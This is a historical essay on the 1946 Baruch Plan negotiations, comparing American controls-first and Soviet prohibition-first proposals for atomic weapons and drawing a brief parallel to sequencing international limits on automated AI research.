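# The 1946 Baruch Plan dispute over who must be bound first, and its parallel in limits on automated AI research

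## The atomic monopoly and the proposal to place it under international control

The Baruch Plan was the United States' proposal for the international control of atomic energy, presented to the United Nations in June 1946. In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic energy under an international authority with powers of ownership, licensing or inspection. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once controls and inspection were working. Five days after the American proposal, the Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons, and turn to controls afterwards. On paper, each government would accept the other's demand, but only after its own had been met. They also disagreed on other issues, above all the veto in the UN Security Council. The talks ended without an agreement in November 1949, by which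 time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### Terms

The sequencing of an agreement is what each party must do, and when, as the agreement comes into force. It matters most when one party is ahead of the others and has something to lose by stopping.

In a rival-first order, the party that is behind accepts its main duties before the leader gives up its advantage. The American proposal was rival-first. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) summarizes it, the United States would guarantee the elimination of its stockpile once the new authority could ensure that no other state was able to build the bomb. The shift from national to international control would happen in stages. In a leader-first order, the leader gives up its advantage before the others accept controls. The Soviet proposal was leader-first, which is why Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from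 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes it as a reversal of the American one. In a simultaneous order, the main duties of all parties take effect together. The Soviet ban was not simultaneous in this sense, even though it would have bound every signatory at once, because only the United States had bombs to destroy.

Two more terms concern the risks between one party's step and the next. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Breakout is leaving the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain the forbidden capability before the others can respond.

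The same question of order arises for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If each generation of systems speeds up the making of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, a small lead could grow into a large one. A country that is ahead might fear that if it stopped first, a rival could continue in secret, overtake it and pull away by the same process. It would therefore have a reason to want a rival-first order, in which its rivals accept limits on automated research before it does. The rival would worry that accepting limits first would make its inferiority permanent. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, made the comparison by asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?"

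### What each side had in 1946

The United States had very few atomic bombs when it offered to give them up in June 1946. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, puts the total at nine or more on 30 June, about two weeks after the offer. All nine were of the Fat Man type, the plutonium design that destroyed Nagasaki. A year later the total was 13. Engineers wanted a version that was easier to manufacture, but they were short of high-explosive castings, the shaped blocks that compress the plutonium core, and of initiators, the small neutron sources that start the chain reaction. Acceptable new castings arrived only in April 1947.

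Production was also in trouble. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, was struggling in 1946 to keep the parts of it that could make more uranium and plutonium. For a time, technical faults threatened to close at least part of the reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, which produced the plutonium. President Harry Truman did not learn the true state of the stockpile until 1947, and someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray". A war was estimated to require about four hundred bombs.

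The nine bombs were a smaller part of the American advantage than the means of making more: the design laboratory at Los Alamos, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the reactors at Hanford, and the people who knew how to run them. Norris and colleagues put the cost of all this from 1940 to mid-1946 at $2.05 billion. If the United States destroyed its bombs but kept the plants, it could build new bombs within a year or so, but it could never take back know-how it had handed over. Both facts made the order of steps harder to settle, because neither side could treat the destruction of the bombs as the whole of the American concession.

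Some of the knowledge was already public. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth report, an official account of the basic science of the bomb. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's 1972 study for the US Congress, notes that the report kept within the government's security limits. Engineering and military details stayed secret. On 1 August 1946, during the UN talks, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The act created "Restricted Data", a special category of classified information on nuclear weapons described in the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List*.

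The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, but it had a crash programme to build one. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, launched the programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, with an order issued through the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945). The order set up a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria, his security chief, with the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa among its members. Stalin charged the committee with finding uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, organising an industry to process it, and developing and producing an atomic bomb. He also told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. A history published by the Wilson Center describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited.

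The Soviet bomb programme went ahead without a diplomatic agreement. In April 1946 a government order, the USSR Council of Ministers' *Issues of Laboratory No.2* (1946), established Design Bureau No. 11, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. On 21 June, two days after the Soviet delegate had proposed a worldwide ban on atomic weapons, the government set out the bureau's work in a secret resolution, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946). The resolution covered two bombs, one modelled on the plutonium device that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and the other on the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

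The Americans did not pause either. In July 1946 they exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on ships. Observers from the UN commission watched, including two from the Soviet Union. One of the Soviet observers, Simon Peter Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive, he told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets", and that they were not afraid.

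The Soviet Union had the advantage in conventional forces. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the US Army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in the nine months after the war. Large Soviet armies remained in Europe, and American officials saw them as a threat that the bomb held in check. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, gives this as the reason the United States refused to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. A Soviet planner could therefore see the bomb as a dangerous American lead, while an American planner could see it as the one thing that offset the Soviet armies.

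In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior American science administrators of the war, advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of this period for its lessons about AI and other new technologies, describes this advice and reports that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, still surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Bush and Conant had been nearly right, since the test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The surprise suggests that many officials had come to count on more time, and a government that expects a long monopoly has less reason to hurry into a bargain over it.

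### The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission

The idea of international control predates the first atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations before an arms race began. Neither did so. The idea became a diplomatic proposal on 15 November 1945, when the United States, Britain and Canada, the three partners in the wartime work, issued a joint declaration in Washington calling for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

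James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, took the proposal to Moscow the next month, to a meeting with the British and Soviet foreign ministers. He had earlier taken a harder line but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, changed his approach after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The Soviets placed atomic energy last on a long agenda and then, to his surprise, agreed to nearly everything. Their one change was that the commission, though created by the General Assembly, would answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security. This was a major change, according to the Department of Energy history. Most members of the Assembly, which decided by majority, leaned towards the United States, but in the Security Council the Soviet Union, as one of five permanent members, could veto whatever it disliked.

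The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The commission's 12 members were Canada and the 11 states then on the Security Council. The permanent five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other six in 1946 were Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland, and only Poland regularly sided with the Soviet Union.

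The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarizes the commission's task as devising ways to ensure that atomic energy would serve only peaceful purposes. The resolution called for proposals on four matters: exchanging basic scientific information, controlling atomic energy to keep it peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and establishing safeguards, including inspection, to protect complying states from those that cheated. It also directed the commission to work in separate stages, each of which should build confidence before the next began. Both governments had accepted this wording in Moscow, but it did not settle whether elimination or safeguards had to come first.

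The American position took shape in the first half of 1946. Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to chair a committee on policy. A board of consultants advised the committee, under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The board's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present an American plan to the commission. Baruch kept most of the report and added penalties that no veto could block.

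The Soviet delegate to the commission was Andrei Gromyko, a career diplomat. His superior, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, cleared the Soviet position at the United Nations with Stalin by coded cable, sometimes down to the wording of a single point.

### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin orders a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. |
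| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada propose a UN commission. |
| 27 December 1945 | The Moscow meeting ends with Soviet agreement to the commission. |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the commission. |
| 17 March 1946 | Acheson's committee sends its report to Byrnes; Truman asks Baruch to lead the negotiations. |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan. |
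| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko presents the Soviet plan. |
| July 1946 | The United States tests two bombs at Bikini Atoll. |
| 31 December 1946 | The commission's first report, with Baruch's proposals in it, goes to the Security Council. Ten members have voted for it; the Soviet Union and Poland have abstained. |
| March 1947 | The Security Council sends the question back to the commission. |
| September 1947 | The commission issues a second report, again without result. |
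| May 1948 | In its third and last report the commission admits a stalemate. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet test. |
| November 1949 | The talks stop. |

Published chronologies disagree on two of these dates. Wu dates the Soviet explosion to 23 September 1949, the day Truman announced it, and the commission's first report to the end of 1947, a year too late. The first error omits the three and a half weeks when the American monopoly had ended but the public did not know. An Air Force unit detected radioactive debris from the explosion over the Pacific in early September.

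## The American order of steps: controls first, bombs given up last

An early idea in Washington would have bound everyone at once. On 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson suggested that the United States consult Britain, approach the Soviet Union, and offer to stop making and developing atomic bombs if the other two promised the same. The United States might also impound the bombs it already had. After a cabinet meeting on 21 September, Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and soon his successor, backed the idea in a memorandum, the State Department's *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. By June 1946, the United States instead wanted its rival bound first and would give up its own bombs only at the end of a long sequence of controls.

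### Bush's plan and the Moscow wording

Vannevar Bush brought stages into American policy with a memorandum he gave Byrnes in November 1945, which Zaidi and Dafoe identify as the first proposal to emphasise them. The memorandum set out three stages. First, a UN agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research. Second, a UN inspection system would start work while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants. They would share the most secret practical know-how last and promise to use it only for commercial purposes. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the third stage.

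This left open what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, offered a tentative answer a few days later. The country would keep making the explosive material but announce that it would not assemble it into bombs. It would store the material as bars for future power plants, and invite inspectors to look at them once a workable inspection system existed. The United States would lose the ability to use the material without warning, since turning bars into bombs would take time. Groves had signed this proposal for an early American concession that others could check, even though he told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were to exist, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". Baruch's plan included no such concession.

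Byrnes adopted a modified form of Bush's plan in December. A committee under two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, had kept the stages but allowed a later one to begin before an earlier one was complete. This weakened the main protection that stages give the leading country, since the United States might have ended up sharing production know-how while another country was still keeping inspectors out. A rival would have had less to fear, because one unfinished step could no longer delay all the later ones.

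The text Byrnes brought back from Moscow was stricter than the plan he had taken there. It kept the joint declaration's wording on "separate stages", each to be completed before the next began. The Americans wanted this wording partly to protect information. Truman had assured Congress in October that international talks would not deal with how to manufacture the bomb. According to Wu, the Soviets accepted the phrase mainly in exchange for their one change to the American text, which tied the commission to the Security Council.

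The sentence the Americans had obtained was less definite than it looked. It referred to "the work of the Commission", so read literally it governed only how a committee would organise its studies and proposals. Baruch later cited it as the basis for transferring control of the atomic industry in stages, which the Soviet Union had never explicitly agreed to.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The five members of the board of consultants under Acheson's committee were Lilienthal, Oppenheimer, and executives from the chemical company Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. They worked for seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out their conclusions.

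The board did not believe that inspection alone could work. If nations promised not to make bombs but kept running their own uranium and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each lawful operation was hiding an unlawful one, and governments would suspect each other of secret work. The board therefore wanted only an international body to run dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a nation would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would have a much simpler task. Acheson's committee agreed, writing in its covering letter that it saw little hope for an agency with "merely police-like powers" facing national programmes restrained only by a promise.

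The international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and plants that turned ore into bomb material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it knew enough to recognise misuse. Nations could do safer work under licence, using "denatured" material that experts then thought could not be made into a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the experts were wrong. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and some time to respond.

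The board's first draft contained almost nothing about the transition to international control, beyond a survey of raw materials as the first step. When Acheson's committee saw the draft in early March 1946, it asked for more. Wu records that the consultants had serious misgivings. They had no illusions about the Soviet Union and accepted that the change would have to come in orderly steps. But they thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, and they expected a schedule drafted in Washington to look like an American scheme and turn other countries against it. They preferred to let the stages emerge in negotiation. Lilienthal also doubted that the group was competent to set them. The consultants agreed to write the section because somebody else would do it if they refused.

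The committee members who wanted a schedule had different reasons. Bush thought that if the change came in a single step, the Soviet Union's larger conventional armies would leave it in the stronger position. He also wanted the stages clear enough to make the plan acceptable, perhaps because a vague promise to give up the monopoly would persuade nobody. Groves asked for the most explicit stages possible, to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Conant had raised the need for stages with the board before it wrote its draft.

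Acheson saw the transition as a test. The Authority would move to the next phase once the first was complete and everyone was "playing pool", but not if the first had revealed bad faith. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over other matters, any of which might wreck the scheme, and did not want the United States to have given away its lead by then. Both he and Conant thought of the finished system mainly as a warning device, which could reveal that a country had begun to build bombs but could not physically stop it. On that view, it made sense for the United States to keep its strength intact until the system was working.

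The resulting section, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, divides the steps into two groups. A few had to come in a certain order or the plan would fail. The Authority had to get control of raw materials before anything else, because it could not account for bomb material without knowing where the ore was. It also had to receive the relevant knowledge before it took on each new task. The order of the other steps was open to negotiation, including those that mattered most to the American monopoly: the transfer or closure of Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and the surrender of the bombs and the stocks of bomb material. The board wrote that the order of these steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

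The board found no technical reason for the bombs to come last. Their place in the sequence was a political choice, which the report left open. It described two ways to write such a choice into the Authority's charter. The charter could delay a step until a certain number of years had passed, or it could make the step depend on a condition, such as the Authority certifying that it had satisfactory control of raw materials. A fixed date lets the waiting party hold the other to a deadline. A condition protects a party that fears being cheated, but invites arguments over whether it has been met.

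The board also estimated what the United States would risk. It expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years even without an agreement, and thought an agreement would only speed this up. The main plants would still be on American soil during the transition. If the plan broke down at any point, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

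Acheson's covering letter, which all five members of his committee signed, came closer to a timetable. It described at least four points at which the United States would disclose information:

1. During the UN talks, it would release what other governments needed in order to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When the Authority came into being, it would hand over most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but no technical know-how.
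3. When the Authority was ready to run industrial plants, it would supply the know-how for them.
4. When the Authority took up research on explosives, at the very end, it would reveal how to build the bomb.

Control over physical things would proceed in a similar order, starting with raw materials, then production plants, then explosives. The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that would otherwise need five years to build atomic weapons. It doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build them that fast, and thought the disclosure would speed up a slower programme only a little.

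The letter gave no date for the end of American bomb production. The plan required the United States to stop "at some stage", which the American government would choose in light of the world situation, but not when it proposed the plan or when the Authority opened. A Soviet reader of the published report could see that the United States might keep adding to its stockpile while the Authority took control of Soviet uranium.

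### Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946

Baruch kept the Authority and the stages, added penalties, and reduced what the Authority would own. The board had wanted the Authority to do all mining and refining. In his speech, Baruch proposed giving it "dominion" over uranium and thorium, but the form of control would depend on the type of deposit. He also asked for as little interference as possible with private, corporate and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as shifting mining and refining to private industry.

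Baruch made the central American promise conditional on controls coming first. The world would have to agree on an adequate system of control, including a renunciation of the bomb, put the system into effective operation, and establish punishments for breaking its rules. The United States proposed that the manufacture of bombs should then stop, that existing bombs be disposed of as the treaty provided, and that the Authority should have full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch repeated the offer "to avoid misunderstanding" and added that it was subject to American constitutional processes, which in practice meant that the Senate would have to approve the treaty.

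Later in the speech, Baruch said the United States would immediately release the information needed for a reasonable understanding of its proposals, and would disclose more once the treaty was ratified and the Authority existed. As the stages of control were reached, the United States would yield national control of its atomic activities "to the extent required by each stage". The Authority's charter would either fix the stages or provide a way to move from one to the next.

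The two promises are hard to reconcile. If the Authority took over Hanford at a middle stage, the United States would lose its source of plutonium, and bomb production would largely end before the full system was working. To continue production until the full system was working, the United States would have to keep Hanford until nearly the end. The speech did not settle when the transfer would happen.

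Baruch proposed no dates for ending production or giving up the bombs, and he did not say how long the survey or any other stage should last. He also did not say who would decide whether the system was "adequate". According to Wu, a later American memorandum added that the charter should specify when national possession and manufacture of atomic weapons would become illegal, but it did not suggest a time. The UN commission's first report gave the commission the power to declare one stage complete and start the next. After ten members voted for that report, the Soviet Union could expect the majority judging both countries' performance to favor the United States.

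Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the missing timetable was a serious fault. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to the president of 23 July, Wallace (1946) asked for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" for setting up international control. He called this sequence the most important single question and thought the talks were drifting towards deadlock over it. He also asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb, long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts, while the United States had none of these. Truman demanded his resignation in September, after Wallace criticised American foreign policy in public.

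### What each side would give and keep

Acheson's letter and Baruch's speech together imply the following sequence, although neither contained a full schedule.

| Step | The Soviet Union gives | The Soviet Union keeps | The United States gives | The United States keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Nothing | Its secret bomb programme | Information needed to understand the proposals | Its bombs, plants and know-how; bomb production continues |
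| Treaty ratified and Authority created | Consent to access and to penalties without a veto | Its ore, plants and laboratories | The same consent, and most remaining scientific knowledge | Its bombs, plants and know-how; bomb production may continue |
| Survey and control of raw materials | The location and size of its uranium and thorium deposits, entry for survey teams, then control of the ore | Its plants and laboratories | The same for its own deposits, and its knowledge of raw materials | Its bombs, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos; bomb production may continue |
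| Authority takes over production | Any plants that make bomb material | Possibly its weapons research | Oak Ridge and Hanford, with the know-how to run such plants | Its existing bombs and the secret of their construction |
| Full system in operation | Any remaining weapons work | Licensed peaceful research and power | Its bombs, all bomb production, Los Alamos and the bomb's design | Licensed peaceful research and power, and its experienced staff |

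The entry on Soviet weapons research is uncertain because neither Baruch nor Acheson's letter gave a date on which a national laboratory would have to close. Baruch wanted the Authority to have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, but Acheson's letter had the Authority take up that work last.

The two sides' burdens differed most in the survey of raw materials, even though it covered the whole world. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the Combined Development Trust, a joint British and American purchasing body, controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The Soviet Union was still searching for uranium ore, one of the things its programme most lacked. A complete survey would have let American planners estimate how many bombs the Soviet Union could make. It would have revealed nothing comparable about the American stockpile, which the United States would still hold at this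 stage.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe this arrangement as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could abandon the process partway, having given up little, but by then the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets it could not take back. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation, so the Soviet Union would have lost its formal veto over atomic matters while the United States kept a practical one.

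They present the survey as something Baruch insisted on, but the consultants had already made it the Authority's first task, for a technical reason. Before Baruch's plan, Acheson had also wanted the United States to be able to stop midway, and the board had offered that ability to American readers as reassurance. But the consultants had left the timing of the American concessions to negotiation, while Baruch made the end of bomb production depend on the completion of the whole system.

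The hidden veto would also have weakened with time. If the United States had walked out during the survey, it would have lost some scientific information, which could have saved a fast rival perhaps a year. It would have lost far more by leaving after it had shared its production know-how and the Authority had built plants in other countries. The Soviet Union could also have walked out, by turning the survey teams away at the border, but it could not have recovered its secrecy by leaving after the survey. The imbalance was therefore greatest at the beginning, when a government had to decide whether to join.

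### The case for the American order

The Americans had good reasons for wanting controls first, the simplest being that nobody could check a bare promise. Baruch told the commission that renunciation without guarantees had failed before and that the public would have no faith in it. If the United States destroyed its bombs relying on a treaty and the Soviet Union kept working in secret, the Americans might not find out until the first Soviet bomb exploded. An inspection system already in operation would give them some warning.

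Baruch did not expect a long warning if a country broke the agreement. Another country might take several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once knowledge had spread and the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. International control would shorten the path to a bomb for any country that later broke the agreement. This was a reason to have detection and punishment working before the United States disarmed, and to release the most dangerous knowledge last.

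The order also meant that the Americans would see whether a government admitted survey teams, and so learn something about its intentions, before they gave up anything they could not replace. If it refused, the United States would still have its bombs. Without that protection the plan might have failed at home, because the Senate would have to approve any treaty. The plan also did nothing to reduce the Soviet armies that the bomb held in check.

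Finally, the United States was offering to give up a weapon that no one else had. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper in State Department records argued that American preeminence would wane, and that the country should therefore take all possible action before other nations had atomic weapons. A government seeking domination could have used the years of monopoly differently. But the expected decline of the American lead also gave the Soviet Union a motive to wait, since each year of talks brought it closer to a bomb and made the American offer worth less.

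In July 1946, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Read literally, that is a standard no inspection system could meet. In November 1945, Truman had signed a joint declaration acknowledging that no safeguards could by themselves guarantee against a nation bent on aggression. The consultants had accepted this and aimed for the lower standard of early warning. If Truman meant what he wrote, the United States might never have taken the last step of giving up its bombs.

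Baruch made the argument from fairness on 8 October, in a speech at Freedom House in New York (Baruch (1946), in *International control of atomic energy*). He asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament in the cause of good will", and said that if equal sacrifice was needed, every country should take part. This is a strong objection to destroying the American bombs first, because the other countries did not yet have any bombs to give up. But his own plan did not divide the sacrifice equally at each step either. Under it, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up control of its uranium while the American bombs stayed where they were. The sacrifices would have become equal only at the end, on a date that nobody had set.

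## The Soviet order of steps: prohibition first, controls afterwards

Baruch had set no date for giving up the American bombs. Gromyko proposed that every country destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, but he gave no date for controls.

### The two papers of 19 June 1946

Gromyko put two papers before the UN commission. The first, Gromyko (1946), *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, was a treaty in eight short articles. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a Moscow collection of official texts, reprints it. In Article 1, the parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to prohibit making or storing them, and to destroy all their stocks, "complete and incomplete", within three months. Article 2 made any violation a grave international crime against humanity. Article 3 gave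 each government six months to pass laws that punished violators severely. The treaty would last indefinitely and did not provide for inspection.

The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), in a cable home that evening, reported that the three months would run from signature, but in the Soviet text they ran from entry into force, which would have come later. The treaty would have entered into force only after the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it. So a majority at the United Nations could not have taken the American bombs away, and the Senate would have had to consent, as it would under Baruch's plan. The United States would not have had to act until the Soviet Union had ratified, but ratifying would not have required the Soviet Union to give up anything that others could check.

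The draft treaty would have banned weapons but not the means of making them. It did not mention mines, uranium plants or reactors, and it did not forbid research. Read literally, it would have let the United States keep Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos and continue to stockpile plutonium, as long as nobody made it into weapons. The Soviet Union could have kept building its own plants and designing a bomb without breaking the treaty until it began to make one. The ban on "incomplete" weapons would presumably have covered finished parts such as plutonium cores, but the draft did not define the word.

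In his second paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), Gromyko asked for two committees, whose tasks are described in the Australian cable. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including technological processes, methods of industrial production, and the forms, sources and locations of raw materials. Acheson's committee had wanted to hold back industrial know-how until the international Authority was ready to run plants, so here too the Soviet order would have moved an American concession earlier. The Soviet Union would have had to tell the others where its ore was, but no survey team would have confirmed it. The other committee would look for ways to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy. It would consider draft treaties such as Gromyko's own, methods of policing production, the organisation of control, and sanctions.

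Under this paper's terms, diplomats could have started work on controls that summer, while governments were still considering the ban. Gromyko was stricter in his speech. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, he said that measures to ensure observance should be considered only after the convention had been implemented. Under either version, no country would have had to accept inspections until a second agreement existed.

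| Time | The United States | The Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty enters into force | Renounces atomic weapons and stops making them | Renounces atomic weapons; may keep its mines, plants and research |
| Within three months | Destroys all its finished and unfinished bombs | Has none to destroy |
| Within six months | Passes a law to punish violators | Passes a law to punish violators |
| Later, with no date | Accepts whatever controls a second agreement contains | Accepts the same controls, and with them the first outside check on its promise |

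Losing the nine or so bombs would have mattered little in itself, since the United States would have kept the plants to replace them. But until it replaced them, it would have had nothing to counter the Soviet armies in Europe, which the treaty did not limit. It would also have lost most of its bargaining power, because its diplomats would have been asking the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants after giving away what the Soviet Union most wanted in return. Between the third month and the sixth, after the United States had destroyed its bombs, the Soviet Union would not even have been required to have a law against making such weapons.

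### The Soviet case

The Soviet delegates appealed first to equality. Their treaty would apply one rule to every country, whereas Baruch's plan would let one country keep its bombs while the others submitted to control. Molotov made this argument to the General Assembly on 29 October 1946 (UN General Assembly, *Forty-second Plenary Meeting*, 1946). He accused the United States of trying to protect its monopoly "in a veiled form" behind an authority that was international only in appearance. He pointed out that countries had agreed to ban poison gas and germ weapons after the First World War. The Assembly itself had already endorsed eliminating atomic weapons in its resolution of January 1946, so he saw no reason to delay a treaty to do so.

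In June 1948, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko argued that the only purpose of control was to enforce a prohibition, and that inspectors would be pointless without a prohibition to enforce. Governments do have to agree on a ban before anyone can enforce it, but they don't have to destroy their bombs before inspectors start work. Baruch's treaty would also have contained a prohibition, to be carried out later.

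The Soviet Union had a much better argument, which was that inspection would expose it to attack. Inspectors and survey teams would have learned where its mines, plants and laboratories were. The United States had so few bombs in 1946 that it could hardly risk wasting one on the wrong place, so a reliable list of targets would have been very valuable to its air force. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have supplied that list while the United States still had the bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States could have rebuilt any bombs it had given up, but the Soviet Union could not have restored its secrecy. By that measure, the Soviet order required a smaller sacrifice from the United States than the American order required from the Soviet Union.

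In July 1946, Wu records, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that inspection could not be reconciled with the sovereignty of states. This was a weaker objection than the one about targets, which he did not raise in public. As Baruch answered in October, every treaty limits what a state may do.

Soviet delegates could also point out that the Americans had given no date. In the Assembly's 1949 debate, they were still quoting Acheson's covering letter of March 1946. The reply, in the United Nations record, was that they had taken the letter out of context and that it had introduced a technical report, not a plan. That was correct, but it did not supply the date. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had submitted a draft treaty. According to the United Nations record, Sweden's delegate, Sandler, said in reviewing the commission's work for the Assembly that the only existing draft convention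 was the one submitted by the minority.

### The American reply

The obvious objection to the Soviet treaty was that nobody could tell whether a country was keeping it. Its preamble cited the bans on gas and germ weapons as a model, but in July 1946 the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, used the same comparison against it. His speech is reported in *Soviet’s Proposal*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He listed earlier agreements that had failed, including those against poisoning wells and using dum-dum bullets. Thirty countries had signed the gas protocol of 1925, he said, yet all the major states had kept researching the weapons it banned. The European powers did refrain from gas attacks on each other's armies in the Second World War, but they also kept stocks of gas for retaliation, whereas a country that had destroyed its atomic bombs would have had none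 to retaliate with.

The provisions for punishment were weak too. According to the same report, Gromyko had told the commission that nations would punish violators within their own borders. That might have deterred a private company, but the Soviet government would have built any Soviet bomb, and it was not going to prosecute itself. On 31 July Gromyko denied that he had meant only national punishment. In Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, another press report, he said the plan presupposed Security Council action, with sanctions if necessary. But the Soviet Union could veto sanctions against itself, as could the United States.

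Gromyko replied in 1948 that one could object to any treaty on the ground that somebody might break it, and that countries made treaties anyway. He was right that the objection, taken alone, would rule out every agreement, including Baruch's. But he left out the danger of discovering a violation late, which is far greater with a secret bomb than with a broken trade treaty.

In the proposals he put to the commission on 5 December 1946, Baruch called an agreement outlawing atomic weapons an essential part of any system of control. But he argued that this agreement alone could neither ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes nor protect those that complied from those that cheated. The text appears in a telegram that Gromyko sent to Moscow, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1946).

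The Americans had reason to fear that the ban might be the only agreement. Molotov came close to admitting this in his speech of 29 October. Once governments had adopted the ban, he said, there would be suitable conditions for "a free and fruitful examination" of the questions relating to control. He was offering only a discussion. If it had failed, the American bombs would already have been gone and the Soviet Union would have had no duty to let anyone inspect its plants. Gromyko went a little further in 1948, when he said that other measures, including the inspection of plants, "can and must" supplement the ban. But neither man proposed that the ban should lapse if an agreement on controls never came.

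### Stalin accepts inspection, autumn 1946

The Soviet position began to shift after a summer of disagreement in the commission. In July Gromyko told a committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that inspection could not guarantee peace. The only real method of control, he said, was cooperation among the United Nations. *Atomic Energy Control*, in Papers Past, reports that he also complained that no country had the right to tell the others to accept its plan or go without a convention. On 2 October the commission's scientific committee reported finding no scientific grounds for thinking effective control impossible. The Soviet member objected only that the conclusions were hypothetical, because the information behind them was incomplete.

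Ten days later Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, wrote to Molotov and Beria. According to the Wilson Center, he called the delegation's approach "passive defense" and urged it to take a more active line. He thought the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. As the Wilson Center describes the letter, he did not ask his superiors to stop insisting that the ban come first. A government could insist on that and still explain in detail how it would let others check its compliance afterwards, which the Soviet Union had not done.

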